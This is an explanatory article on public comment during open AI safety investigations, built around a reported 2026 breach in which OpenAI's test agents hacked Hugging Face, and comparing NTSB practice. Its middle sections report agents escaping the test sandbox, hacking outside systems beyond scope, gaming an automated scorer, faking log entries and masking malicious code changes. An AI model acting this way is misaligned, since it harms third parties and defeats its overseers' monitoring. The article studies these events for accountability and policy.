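# Public statements about open AI safety investigations before the findings are published

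## What counts as commenting on an open AI safety investigation?

An AI safety investigation is an inquiry into an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. The investigation is open from the day it begins until the investigators publish their written findings, which state what happened and why, and give the evidence. Commenting on an open investigation means speaking publicly, during that period, about the inquiry, the event or the people who may be responsible. Investigators, the companies they are investigating, officials at other agencies, legislators, lawyers and outside experts all do this.

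Months can pass before an investigation's findings are published. People who use the system want to know sooner whether they are at risk, but the investigators may not know yet. Rules made for AI are few and recent, so much of the practice comes from older fields such as aviation and financial regulation. Most of the AI examples date from 2026. The best documented is the July breach in which OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By December, at least seven bodies had begun inquiries that touched on it.

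### The inquiries that can run at once

The inquiries into one incident differ in purpose as well as in who runs them. The usual pattern is this:

| Inquiry | Who runs it | What it is for | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | The company that built the system | Containing the damage, fixing the fault, explaining it to users | An incident report, if the company chooses to publish one |
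| Outside evaluation by consent | Independent researchers whom the company lets in | Checking what happened without relying on the company's word | A report, on terms that both sides accept beforehand |
| Safety investigation | A public body such as an accident board | Finding causes and preventing a repeat | A final report, usually with recommendations |
| Enforcement investigation | A regulator or attorney general | Deciding whether a company broke a law | A decision, a settlement, a lawsuit, or a quiet closure |
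| Criminal investigation | Police and prosecutors | Deciding whether someone committed a crime | Charges, or a decision not to bring any |
| Lawsuit | A court, once a plaintiff files a claim | Settling who is liable and for what | A judgment or a settlement |
| Legislative inquiry | A committee or a single legislator | Informing new law and putting pressure on a company | A committee report, a hearing record, or nothing |

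The developer usually starts investigating first because it holds the logs. It has better access than anyone else, but also more to lose from the findings. OpenAI (2026) published an account of the breach on 21 July, calling it "preliminary findings", and added to it on 28 and 29 July. By then it was working with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI closed the inquiry with a technical report on 26 August.

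Outside evaluators can correct for this only as far as the company lets them. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to examine its agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the range of dates they could study, and OpenAI's own investigation process and planned fixes were out of scope. METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR took no payment, though it accepted roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where marked in the text. It also acknowledged that some of its drafting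 and redaction decisions were affected by a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders.

Neither of these was a safety investigation in the aviation sense. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and train derailments to find out why they happened, and leaves blame and liability to others. AI has no counterpart. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, in remarks published in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, point out that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the breach and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach did so with OpenAI's consent. They want Congress to create a body that can compel documents and testimony. METR has also called for independent investigations of root causes, and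 The Decoder reports that narrower early ones could give the public basic facts sooner. For now, people who talk about an "AI safety investigation" nearly always mean one of the other six inquiries in the table.

More bodies run enforcement investigations than any other kind. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* describes a broad inquiry into AI companies on that basis. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a coalition of 15 other states were seeking information from OpenAI at the same time, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The European Commission can investigate companies under the EU's AI Act and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales.

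The remaining inquiries have produced less. The FBI had announced no criminal investigation by September, according to Boston 25 News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. In Congress, senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate sets of questions, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). One of them, the Republican Josh Hawley, sent 16 questions to its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). California sued on 16 November.

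### Finding causes and assigning blame

Finding causes and assigning blame are different tasks that use the same facts. An investigator looking for causes wants to identify every condition without which the incident would not have happened, including conditions that were nobody's fault, such as a previously unknown software flaw. An investigator assigning blame starts from a legal duty and has to show that a particular person or company breached it, sometimes with a particular state of mind.

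Investigators could establish everything that led an AI agent to break into a computer and still find no crime under American law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said in a story carried by Boston 25 News that even if an AI agent meant to break in, prosecutors would find it hard to attribute that intention to the company.

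A company can also be at fault without having caused the incident. California claims in its lawsuit, among other things, that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court agreed, OpenAI would be liable for those statements even if they played no part in the breach.

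Everyday language blurs the difference between explaining a cause and making an accusation. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that Bonta did both when he announced the lawsuit, calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety.

### Five kinds of statement

We can sort public comments by what the speaker claims to know. In an invented case, an AI agent that a company called Larkfield sells to clinics deletes thousands of patient appointments overnight. While the inquiry is open, people might say any of the following.

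- Confirmation that an investigation exists: "The health regulator has opened an inquiry into the lost appointments."
- Verified fact: "The agent deleted 4,100 records between 2:10 and 2:50 a.m. on 3 March."
- Protective warning: "Clinics that use this agent should withdraw its permission to delete records today."
- Provisional explanation: "The agent probably mistook the records for duplicates after a software update."
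- Judgement of fault: "Larkfield was reckless to give the agent that permission."

A regulator that confirms an investigation makes no claim about the event under investigation, so the confirmation stays true whatever the investigators conclude. It can still do harm, since customers and shareholders may take an inquiry for a verdict, and it can tip off someone who might destroy documents. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the agency's investigation and declined to say more. The spokesperson took no position on whether any company had broken the law.

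A verified fact can still mislead. Someone who hears "4,100 records" may assume that this is the total. Negative statements are especially easy to misread. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that "based on our review to date" it had found no other activity on the scale of the Hugging Face breach. This described what the review had found so far, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that nothing else on that scale had happened.

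Someone can warn clinics without knowing the cause, as long as they know that the agent deletes records it should keep. An unnecessary warning would leave some clinics without a convenience for a week, which is less harmful than more patients losing their appointments because nobody warned clinics about a real fault. This difference gives warnings the strongest case for being made early. They still have a drawback, because buyers will take a warning about a named product to mean that the product is dangerous.

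A speaker who offers a provisional explanation is answering the question that the investigators are still trying to settle. If the guess is wrong, witnesses may already have adjusted their memories to match it, engineers may have stopped looking for other causes, and a correction rarely reaches as many people as the first version. AI agents add a further difficulty, because investigators have to read long records of an agent's actions and reasoning to explain why it acted as it did. METR had more than a thousand such records from the breach and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

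A judgement of fault carries the most risk, because the speaker must be right about the facts, the cause and the standard of conduct. A speaker who makes a false accusation may be sued for defamation. If the speaker also has a say in the outcome, they risk prejudgement, which means publicly treating the outcome as settled before the evidence is in. Officials often avoid this by speaking conditionally. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), Bonta said that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable", and then that his office was "committed to determining if that is the case here". Hawley, by contrast, called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" as he opened his inquiry, according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

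Statements usually mix different kinds of content. OpenAI's July page included verified facts about how the agents reached the internet, material to help other companies defend themselves, and an explanation of what the agents were trying to achieve. It makes sense to classify each sentence separately and ask how the speaker could know it.

Refusals to comment and leaks are the two remaining borderline cases. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment in July. Such a refusal conveys almost nothing, since the bureau might give the same answer whether or not it had a case. A leak conveys a lot and affects the public like an official comment, except that no one has to stand behind it. The FTC's spokesperson only confirmed its inquiry, but a person who spoke anonymously because the inquiry was confidential described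 the laws at issue and the agency's plan to seek testimony from top executives.

### From first report to written findings

Most inquiries begin when someone who has been harmed goes to the authorities or when a company reports itself. Both happened in July, when Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source the following week. Companies comment most at this early stage, before they know much about what happened.

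Investigators then request information, and their first requests may be mild. In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to Altman telling OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Later requests can be compulsory. American agencies can issue a subpoena or a civil investigative demand, an order to hand over documents or testimony before any lawsuit exists. The European Commission sends a "request for information", a set of formal questions that may come before it opens a case. Not all agencies publicise these steps. The FTC took its first steps before OpenAI's disclosure in July, but the public learned of the inquiry only at the end of September.

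Officials most often speak when they formally open an investigation, and they usually say little beyond naming the company and the law in question. The formal opening can come before or after they ask for information. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served his subpoena weeks later. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, and by December unnamed people expected it to launch formal proceedings, which officially open a case against a named company. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. An outsider might say the company is "under investigation" in either situation, even though the Commission had not yet opened a formal case.

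People use the phrase "preliminary findings" for at least three things. Accident investigators publish a preliminary report of verified facts that draws no conclusion about cause. A regulator's preliminary findings in an enforcement case are a provisional accusation, which the company can answer before any decision. OpenAI used the phrase for its first account of what happened in July, which included an explanation.

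The last stage is the final decision or report, though "final" can mislead here too. California's investigation led to a complaint, which sets out allegations the state hopes to prove. No court had ruled on any of them. Bonta spoke of "80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK, these were cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, and nobody had confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks.

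An incident can have published findings and open investigations at the same time. OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August. Hawley opened his inquiry two weeks later, and California, the FTC and the Commission were still gathering information in the autumn. From late August onwards, an OpenAI spokesperson who repeated the company's findings was also commenting on several open investigations run by others.

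### Who is bound, and by what

No single rule governs public statements about open investigations. Confidentiality laws limit what agencies may disclose from the material they collect, and consumer-protection laws prohibit companies from misleading the public. Contracts can set further limits when access depends on consent, as when METR agreed to let OpenAI make redactions. In air accident inquiries, a company signs a party agreement that lets it take part and limits what it may say. Professional rules bar lawyers from making remarks that could prejudice a trial. Much of the rest is habit, including the standard refusal to discuss an open case.

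Speakers therefore face different risks. An agency employee who leaks a document may be breaking the law. An outside evaluator who ignores the agreed terms breaches a contract and probably won't be invited back. Company executives can say a good deal as long as it is true, though a plaintiff may later use their statements against them. Senators have very wide freedom to comment, and a commentator with no role in the case has little to worry about beyond defamation.

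One person can also move between these positions. In September, Bonta told a conference that his office was examining OpenAI and Anthropic and that the matter was "a top priority", according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. He was then an investigator who had not yet decided whether to act. By mid-November he was a plaintiff, and his role included publicly accusing OpenAI.

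## What did AI developers say about the 2026 incidents before findings were published?

Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a detailed public account of an incident within days of working out roughly what had happened, weeks before the full findings came out. Their early statements about which AI systems had acted were mostly accurate, but they were less accurate about why the agents had acted as they did and how many incidents there had been.

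### The first statements about Hugging Face

Hugging Face made the first statement, on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. It did not know which AI model had powered the agents. It had brought in outside forensic specialists and advised users to replace their access tokens, the secret codes that programs use to log in to an account.

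According to its later technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Engineers traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had found one of OpenAI's server names.

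OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. It said it was sharing preliminary findings "to help defenders understand what happened" and to show what models could now do, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation that day. He also said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

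These are the main claims from those two weeks, grouped into the five kinds of statement, with the status of each at the end of August.

| Date | Claim | Kind | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face: an autonomous AI system ran the intrusion | Verified fact | Held up |
| 16 July | Hugging Face: users should replace their access tokens | Protective warning | Sound, since agents had collected 14 user credentials that were exposed online |
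| 16 July | Hugging Face: the attacker used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one | Provisional explanation | Wrong, since the agents ran on OpenAI's own models during an internal test |
| 21 July | OpenAI: the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model" | Verified fact | The attribution held, but a week later OpenAI called the second model a research prototype never intended for release |
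| 21 July | OpenAI: the agents were fixated on solving the test | Provisional explanation | Partly right, though METR found a different immediate aim |
| 21 July | Delangue: OpenAI had no malicious intent | Judgement of fault | Untested, because METR and Redwood studied the agents and not the company's conduct |
| 28 July | OpenAI: no model planned for upcoming release took part in the Hugging Face breach | Verified fact | Held up, but covered only Hugging Face |
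| 29 July | OpenAI: METR and Redwood are assessing the models' behaviour | Confirmation that an investigation exists | They reported on 26 August |

Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model had been used, but both possibilities it offered assumed an outsider who had chosen a model in order to attack. It then argued, on that assumption, that no usage policy had bound the attacker, while the safety filters on commercial models had blocked its own staff from analysing the attack. The staff did run into that problem, but the comparison was weaker than it looked because the supposed attacker was a developer testing its own models with the safeguards turned down.

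OpenAI's 28 July statement about upcoming releases was accurate but incomplete, and it gave readers no reason to ask about an incident the company disclosed in August. OpenAI said then that on 19 July a different internal model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra, had found material left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems. The company says this model had different final training from Astra and was not intended for release either.

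The July page also gave little detail about what the agents had done inside OpenAI. It mentioned that they had moved through a "research testing environment". By then the company's responders had removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI gave more detail at Black Hat, a security conference, and then in its August report. The agents had been able to read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

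### What the agents were after

Of the July statements, OpenAI's explanation of the models' motive has held up worst. The company wrote, "All evidence suggests that the models were hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym." By this account, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might have the test's solutions and broke in to take them.

METR came to a different view after reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. Many ExploitGym tasks, perhaps 30 to 40% by the test creators' estimate, cannot be solved in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving notes for one another in a software store that OpenAI ran to let them install packages. Within hours of setting up this message board, they had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right answer to any task.

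The agents did not think this would be enough. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would review the record of their work and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. So they looked for information about the scorer, and hoped to find records of other test runs at Hugging Face. METR judged that learning how to get past the scorer was a stronger motive than stealing answers. OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were worried about, so their effort did nothing for their scores.

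OpenAI's August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI still called agents looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. It also reported that in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. A search for answers can't explain why they continued after finding them. METR's account fits this behavior better, although the AI agents that read the records for METR ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR said it could not rule out deception in their analysis.

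The July page also never said how many agents had taken part, and it sometimes referred to "the model" in the singular. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The number matters for the explanation because "hyperfocused" describes a single agent fixated on its task. METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and OpenAI agreed in August that some had stopped reasoning about what would help them finish their own work.

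Some press coverage went further than OpenAI had. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's technical review, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The August reports contradict Fortune's account. METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI published an excerpt of one agent's reasoning in which the agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized".

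After METR reported, critics took the opposite position. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote, in remarks published by Common Dreams, "The goal wasn't just to cheat, but to hide it." METR's evidence partly supports this. At least 20% of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small faked entries. But in the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about faking records were targeting the automated scorer, never people. Common Dreams wrote in its own summary that the agents hid their behaviour from OpenAI's human staff. There is much less evidence for this, though METR did find a few agents attaching innocent-looking notes to malicious code changes.

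### What the outside investigators could publish

METR and Redwood reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, and it covered seven questions about what the agents did and why. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for any investigation of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. Three topics from METR's earlier proposal were left out:

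- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how to fix it

OpenAI's choice of dates, 26 June to 13 July, was also a limitation. The company said it chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to the software store that day, and the last because that was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR had no remit to check the reason given for the first date. The period left out the early message boards of May and the days after 13 July, up to 19 July, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

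OpenAI's control over METR's public report went beyond removing confidential details. METR's private report to the company quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim excerpts in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also gave general feedback, and in response METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR says it stands by its substantive conclusions.

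OpenAI saw METR's report in advance and drew on it for its own. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not tasked with confirming its claims. This at least means the two accounts of motive were not written to match. METR's staff also could not run the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had restricted access to it, but they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

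OpenAI had retained CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, whereas METR and Redwood published under their own names.

The agreement covered the joint report, and the investigators could speak more freely in their own writing. In the week of publication, one of them posted a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The investigator noted that these views did not represent their employer or fellow investigators. OpenAI had also called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, but had not suggested that it might be the last.

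### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic began reviewing its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement and because of it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations during hacking tests. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the test partner involved, and tried to notify the three organisations, one of which it could not reach. It published on 30 July and wrote that the post reflected its "current understanding".

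In the post, Anthropic gave verified facts, including that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and that six of them had led to the incidents. It also urged other developers to check their own records. Its provisional explanation was that a "misunderstanding" with Irregular had left the test machines able to reach the internet, although Claude had been told that they could not.

Anthropic then judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the set-up in which a model runs, and alignment is the question of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. This conclusion suits a company that sells the model, since a faulty set-up is easier to repair. To its credit, Anthropic also published evidence against it. In all four runs of one test, its Opus 4.7 model eventually recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but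 this did not make it stop. Another model, Mythos 5, reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published it. Only the newest of the three models stopped when it saw that its target was real.

Anthropic reached this conclusion while it was still discussing an outside review with METR. It acknowledged that the comparison between models was weak because the three incidents were not a controlled experiment, and said it would need more testing to be confident that newer models behave better.

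Anthropic made a small correction to the post within days, on 3 August, changing the name it had given for the test in which the OpenAI incident happened. In September it disclosed a more serious error in a longer assessment. It had missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In July it had dated the earliest incidents to April. The company explained that it had relied on an AI-driven search of the records, partly because of their volume and partly to disclose quickly, and that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure to 9 September and reports that Anthropic had since widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

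Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had already written to Anthropic in August. A follow-up letter from his office listed questions he thought the company had not fully answered, including whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said its models had hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing, Axios reported.

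### Did the companies speak too soon?

People have accused the developers of speaking both too soon and too late. Both accusations can be true of the same company because they concern different parts of what the developers said.

The worry about early statements is that the company holding the logs gives its account first and others repeat it. Something like this happened in July. Early reporting used OpenAI's framing of the breach, that the agents were trying to do as well as possible on a test, and the public had no other account of the motive until METR reported five weeks later. Anthropic could have had the same advantage, because it named its partner's part in the misconfiguration and classed the failure as operational before any outsider had examined it.

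OpenAI's page labelled its findings preliminary from the start and said it was publishing them to help people who defend computer systems. That reason justifies some parts of the page better than others. Defenders needed to know that AI agents could break out of a test and into another company's servers. The information about the vulnerable software was less useful to them until 28 July, when OpenAI named the software after withholding its name while working with the vendor on a fix. Defenders did not need a theory of motive to protect their servers, and the phrase "all evidence suggests" was too strong for an inquiry that was about two days old.

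METR's experience suggests how much an explanation can change in a few weeks. It had planned a single two-day visit. For its first two visits, it worked from about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Before its third visit, in mid-August, METR had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' project, but it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. On that visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records, and METR looked for tampering and found the faked entries. Even an independent report published at the beginning of August would have missed one of the main findings.

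Anthropic's response to OpenAI's announcement is a good argument for disclosing early. The announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found break-ins that neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed. If OpenAI had not disclosed its involvement until its technical report was ready, those organisations would probably have waited another month to learn of the break-ins. The useful parts of the announcement were the attribution and the fact of the escape, both of which OpenAI had confirmed with Hugging Face by 20 July.

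Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that revisions are not evidence that public reporting failed, but that changing claims silently would be a failure. OpenAI's July updates meet that standard because the company dated each one and left the original phrase "pre-release model" lower on the page, so readers can see what changed and when. Anthropic also dated its August correction, and when it disclosed the fourth incident, it explained why it had missed that incident earlier.

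### Did they speak too late?

OpenAI took one day to disclose its agents' connection to the breach after discovering it, which is hard to call slow. The complaint about delay applies more strongly to what the company had seen before then.

In late May, an internal team noticed one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the software store as a message board and as a way to move through the network. On-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the store, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the store's maker the next day. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the public internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

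OpenAI's July statement included none of this. OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was true of the alert on 19 July. But Hugging Face had cut the agents off six days earlier, and OpenAI made the connection only with Hugging Face's help. The public learned the full sequence of missed signs on 26 August.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realize that the message board existed or understand the significance of what the agents were doing on it. If so, OpenAI could not have warned anyone in June, because the people who would have decided to issue a warning did not understand that there was anything to warn about. The late disclosure would then be mainly the result of a failure to pass information up the company. This doesn't explain why the July page left out the earlier signs, though OpenAI may still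 have been piecing them together.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The post's wording is the stronger admission because it concedes that OpenAI fell short of a standard, while the report's wording describes only a missed opportunity.

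Anthropic's delay was longer. Its models broke into outside systems from January onwards, but it found the first cases only in late July. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so outsiders were unlikely to raise the alarm. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until the July review. It concedes that live monitoring and a closer reading of the transcripts could have exposed the problem sooner. Anthropic began notifying the victims three days after finding the three incidents and told the public after six, so almost all of the delay came before anyone at the company had looked.

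## How do accident investigators control what is said before their report?

When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash, it invites the manufacturer to help, and the manufacturer agrees to leave public comment to the board until the final report. In the meantime, the board tells the public the facts it has verified. By contrast, OpenAI published its own explanation of the Hugging Face breach while other inquiries were still open, and it could strike non-public details from METR's report.

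Two documents set these terms: section 831.13 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (the collected rules of US federal agencies) and the party agreement.

### The rule, step by step

In the text that FindLaw publishes, the rule applies to anything related to the accident, anything the NTSB collects (photographs, interview statements, recorder data), and anything about the status of the investigation. A company that told a reporter "they interviewed our engineers on Tuesday" would be releasing covered information, even though the remark reveals nothing about the cause.

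It is less clear how far the rule covers records that a company held before the accident. When the NTSB was revising the rule, a law firm asked it to exempt these records and sent a 2008 letter in which the board's general counsel had treated them as exempt. The board declined, replying in *Investigation Procedures* (2017), the notice that introduced the current version, that the definition had to stay flexible because training and maintenance records can be critical to a major investigation. So a company can't assume it may publish its own files while the inquiry is open.

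Participants must promptly give the NTSB any covered information they obtain. A board member is the official spokesperson at the scene. That member may release only facts and must coordinate with the investigator-in-charge, the NTSB employee who runs the inquiry. The investigator-in-charge and the board's communications staff may also brief reporters, families and elected officials.

A party may not comment on a fact even after the board has announced it. If a board member tells reporters that a bolt was missing, the manufacturer cannot add that the bolt was a minor part or that a supplier fitted it. People would hear that comment as coming from inside the investigation. The guidance attached to the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, the form that parties sign, explains that the public will find an investigation credible only if it speaks "with one voice". In 2017 the board added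 that early releases may be wrong or incomplete, take effort to correct, and slow the inquiry.

The rule makes an exception for a party's internal safety work, allowing it to share information with staff who "have a need to know for the purpose of addressing a safety issue". The text doesn't mention urgency, though people often describe this as an exception for urgent fixes. If the staff plan an improvement as a result, the company must tell the investigator-in-charge before making it. Older NTSB guidance required permission for this sharing. When the board revised the rule, manufacturers warned that tight limits would discourage engineers from sharing safety information, and the board adopted the "need to know" wording that Boeing and the American Trucking Associations suggested.

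Parties need the investigator-in-charge's approval to release any other facts, including in a letter to customers. A manufacturer that wants to warn airlines about a part must therefore submit a draft first, and the rule sets no deadline for an answer. Parties can get approval only for facts. The guidance tells them not to offer outsiders any opinions or analysis, and they may not discuss possible findings until the board adopts its final report.

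Sorted by kind of statement, the position before the final report is this:

| Kind of statement | The NTSB | A company that is a party |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation that an investigation exists | Yes | Needs approval, since the rule covers an investigation's status |
| Verified fact | Yes | Needs approval |
| Protective warning | Yes, as a safety recommendation, which it can designate as urgent | Freely to staff who need to know, and to customers with approval |
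| Provisional explanation | No | Not in public, though it may send the NTSB proposed findings in writing |
| Judgement of fault | No, nor in the final report | No |

### What a company gains by signing

A party's engineers join the groups that examine the wreckage and records. They can attend the daily progress meetings and comment on draft factual reports. Their company receives the field notes of every group, including those it did not join. The company can learn of a defect in its product early enough to fix it. At a public hearing, parties can question other participants.

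In return for taking part in an NTSB investigation, the company must not withhold relevant information. It may not send lawyers or insurers' representatives, and it may not later claim in court that records it received through the investigation are privileged. The NTSB does the analysis without the parties. It calls participation "a privilege" that confers no rights, and can withdraw that privilege.

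Airlines asked for more protection against removal from investigations. United Airlines wanted a third party, such as a federal judge, to hold a hearing first. The NTSB refused, saying that removal does not take away a significant property interest. It called removal "a tool of last resort" that it had rarely needed.

The National Air Disaster Alliance, which represents victims' families, made the opposite objection, that companies with a strong economic interest in the outcome dominate the process. It asked for a place for family organisations. The NTSB replied that parties only help to gather facts and that it decides the cause itself. This addresses the worry about who decides, but the manufacturer still sees much of the evidence long before the families do.

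The NTSB can subpoena records and testimony from anyone, so a company that stays out of an investigation can still be made to hand over evidence, but without the access that participants get.

### Tesla in 2018

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, while running on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The driver, Walter Huang, died. Tesla became a party to the investigation. According to the timeline in *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018), Tesla wrote on 27 March that it did not know the cause and would share no more details until the investigation was over.

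Three days later Tesla published details from the car's logs. It confirmed that Autopilot had been on and said that Huang had received warnings to hold the wheel "earlier in the drive". It also said that he had a clear view of the barrier for about five seconds, "but the vehicle logs show that no action was taken" (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Each of these was a factual claim, but together they suggested that the driver was at fault.

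The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described what followed in a letter to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, which the NTSB (2018) placed on its public record. On 6 April he had phoned Musk, explained the rules and warned that the board typically revokes the status of parties that break them. Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party. Around 10 April, shortly after Huang's family hired a law firm, Tesla issued a statement blaming Huang for the crash. It did not tell the NTSB beforehand. The next day Sumwalt told Musk that the board was removing Tesla as a party, and he wrote that the statement was incomplete and speculated about the cause. Tesla remained a party to two other NTSB investigations.

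Tesla said it had left the investigation of its own accord. In an emailed statement, which appears in Korosec (2018), *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, the company called it "unacceptable" to keep information from the public for more than a year and argued that doing so harmed public safety. Tesla said misleading claims had made Autopilot look dangerous when the system made driving safer, and that its agreement with the NTSB kept it from correcting them. It also accused the NTSB of releasing incomplete information itself and said it would complain to Congress.

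The complaint about delay has some merit. Tesla said the process takes 12 to 24 months, and during that time critics outside the investigation could comment freely on Autopilot while Tesla could not reply. The NTSB had itself tweeted on 27 March that it was unclear whether the automated system had been active. The tweet was accurate but drew attention to Autopilot.

But Tesla's April statement did little for the safety interest that Tesla cited. It gave Autopilot users no warning about barriers, though Tesla could have asked the investigator-in-charge to approve one. Its main statistic compared deaths per mile in all American vehicles with those in cars that had Autopilot hardware, whether or not the system was on. Even a fair comparison could not have shown why this car hit the barrier.

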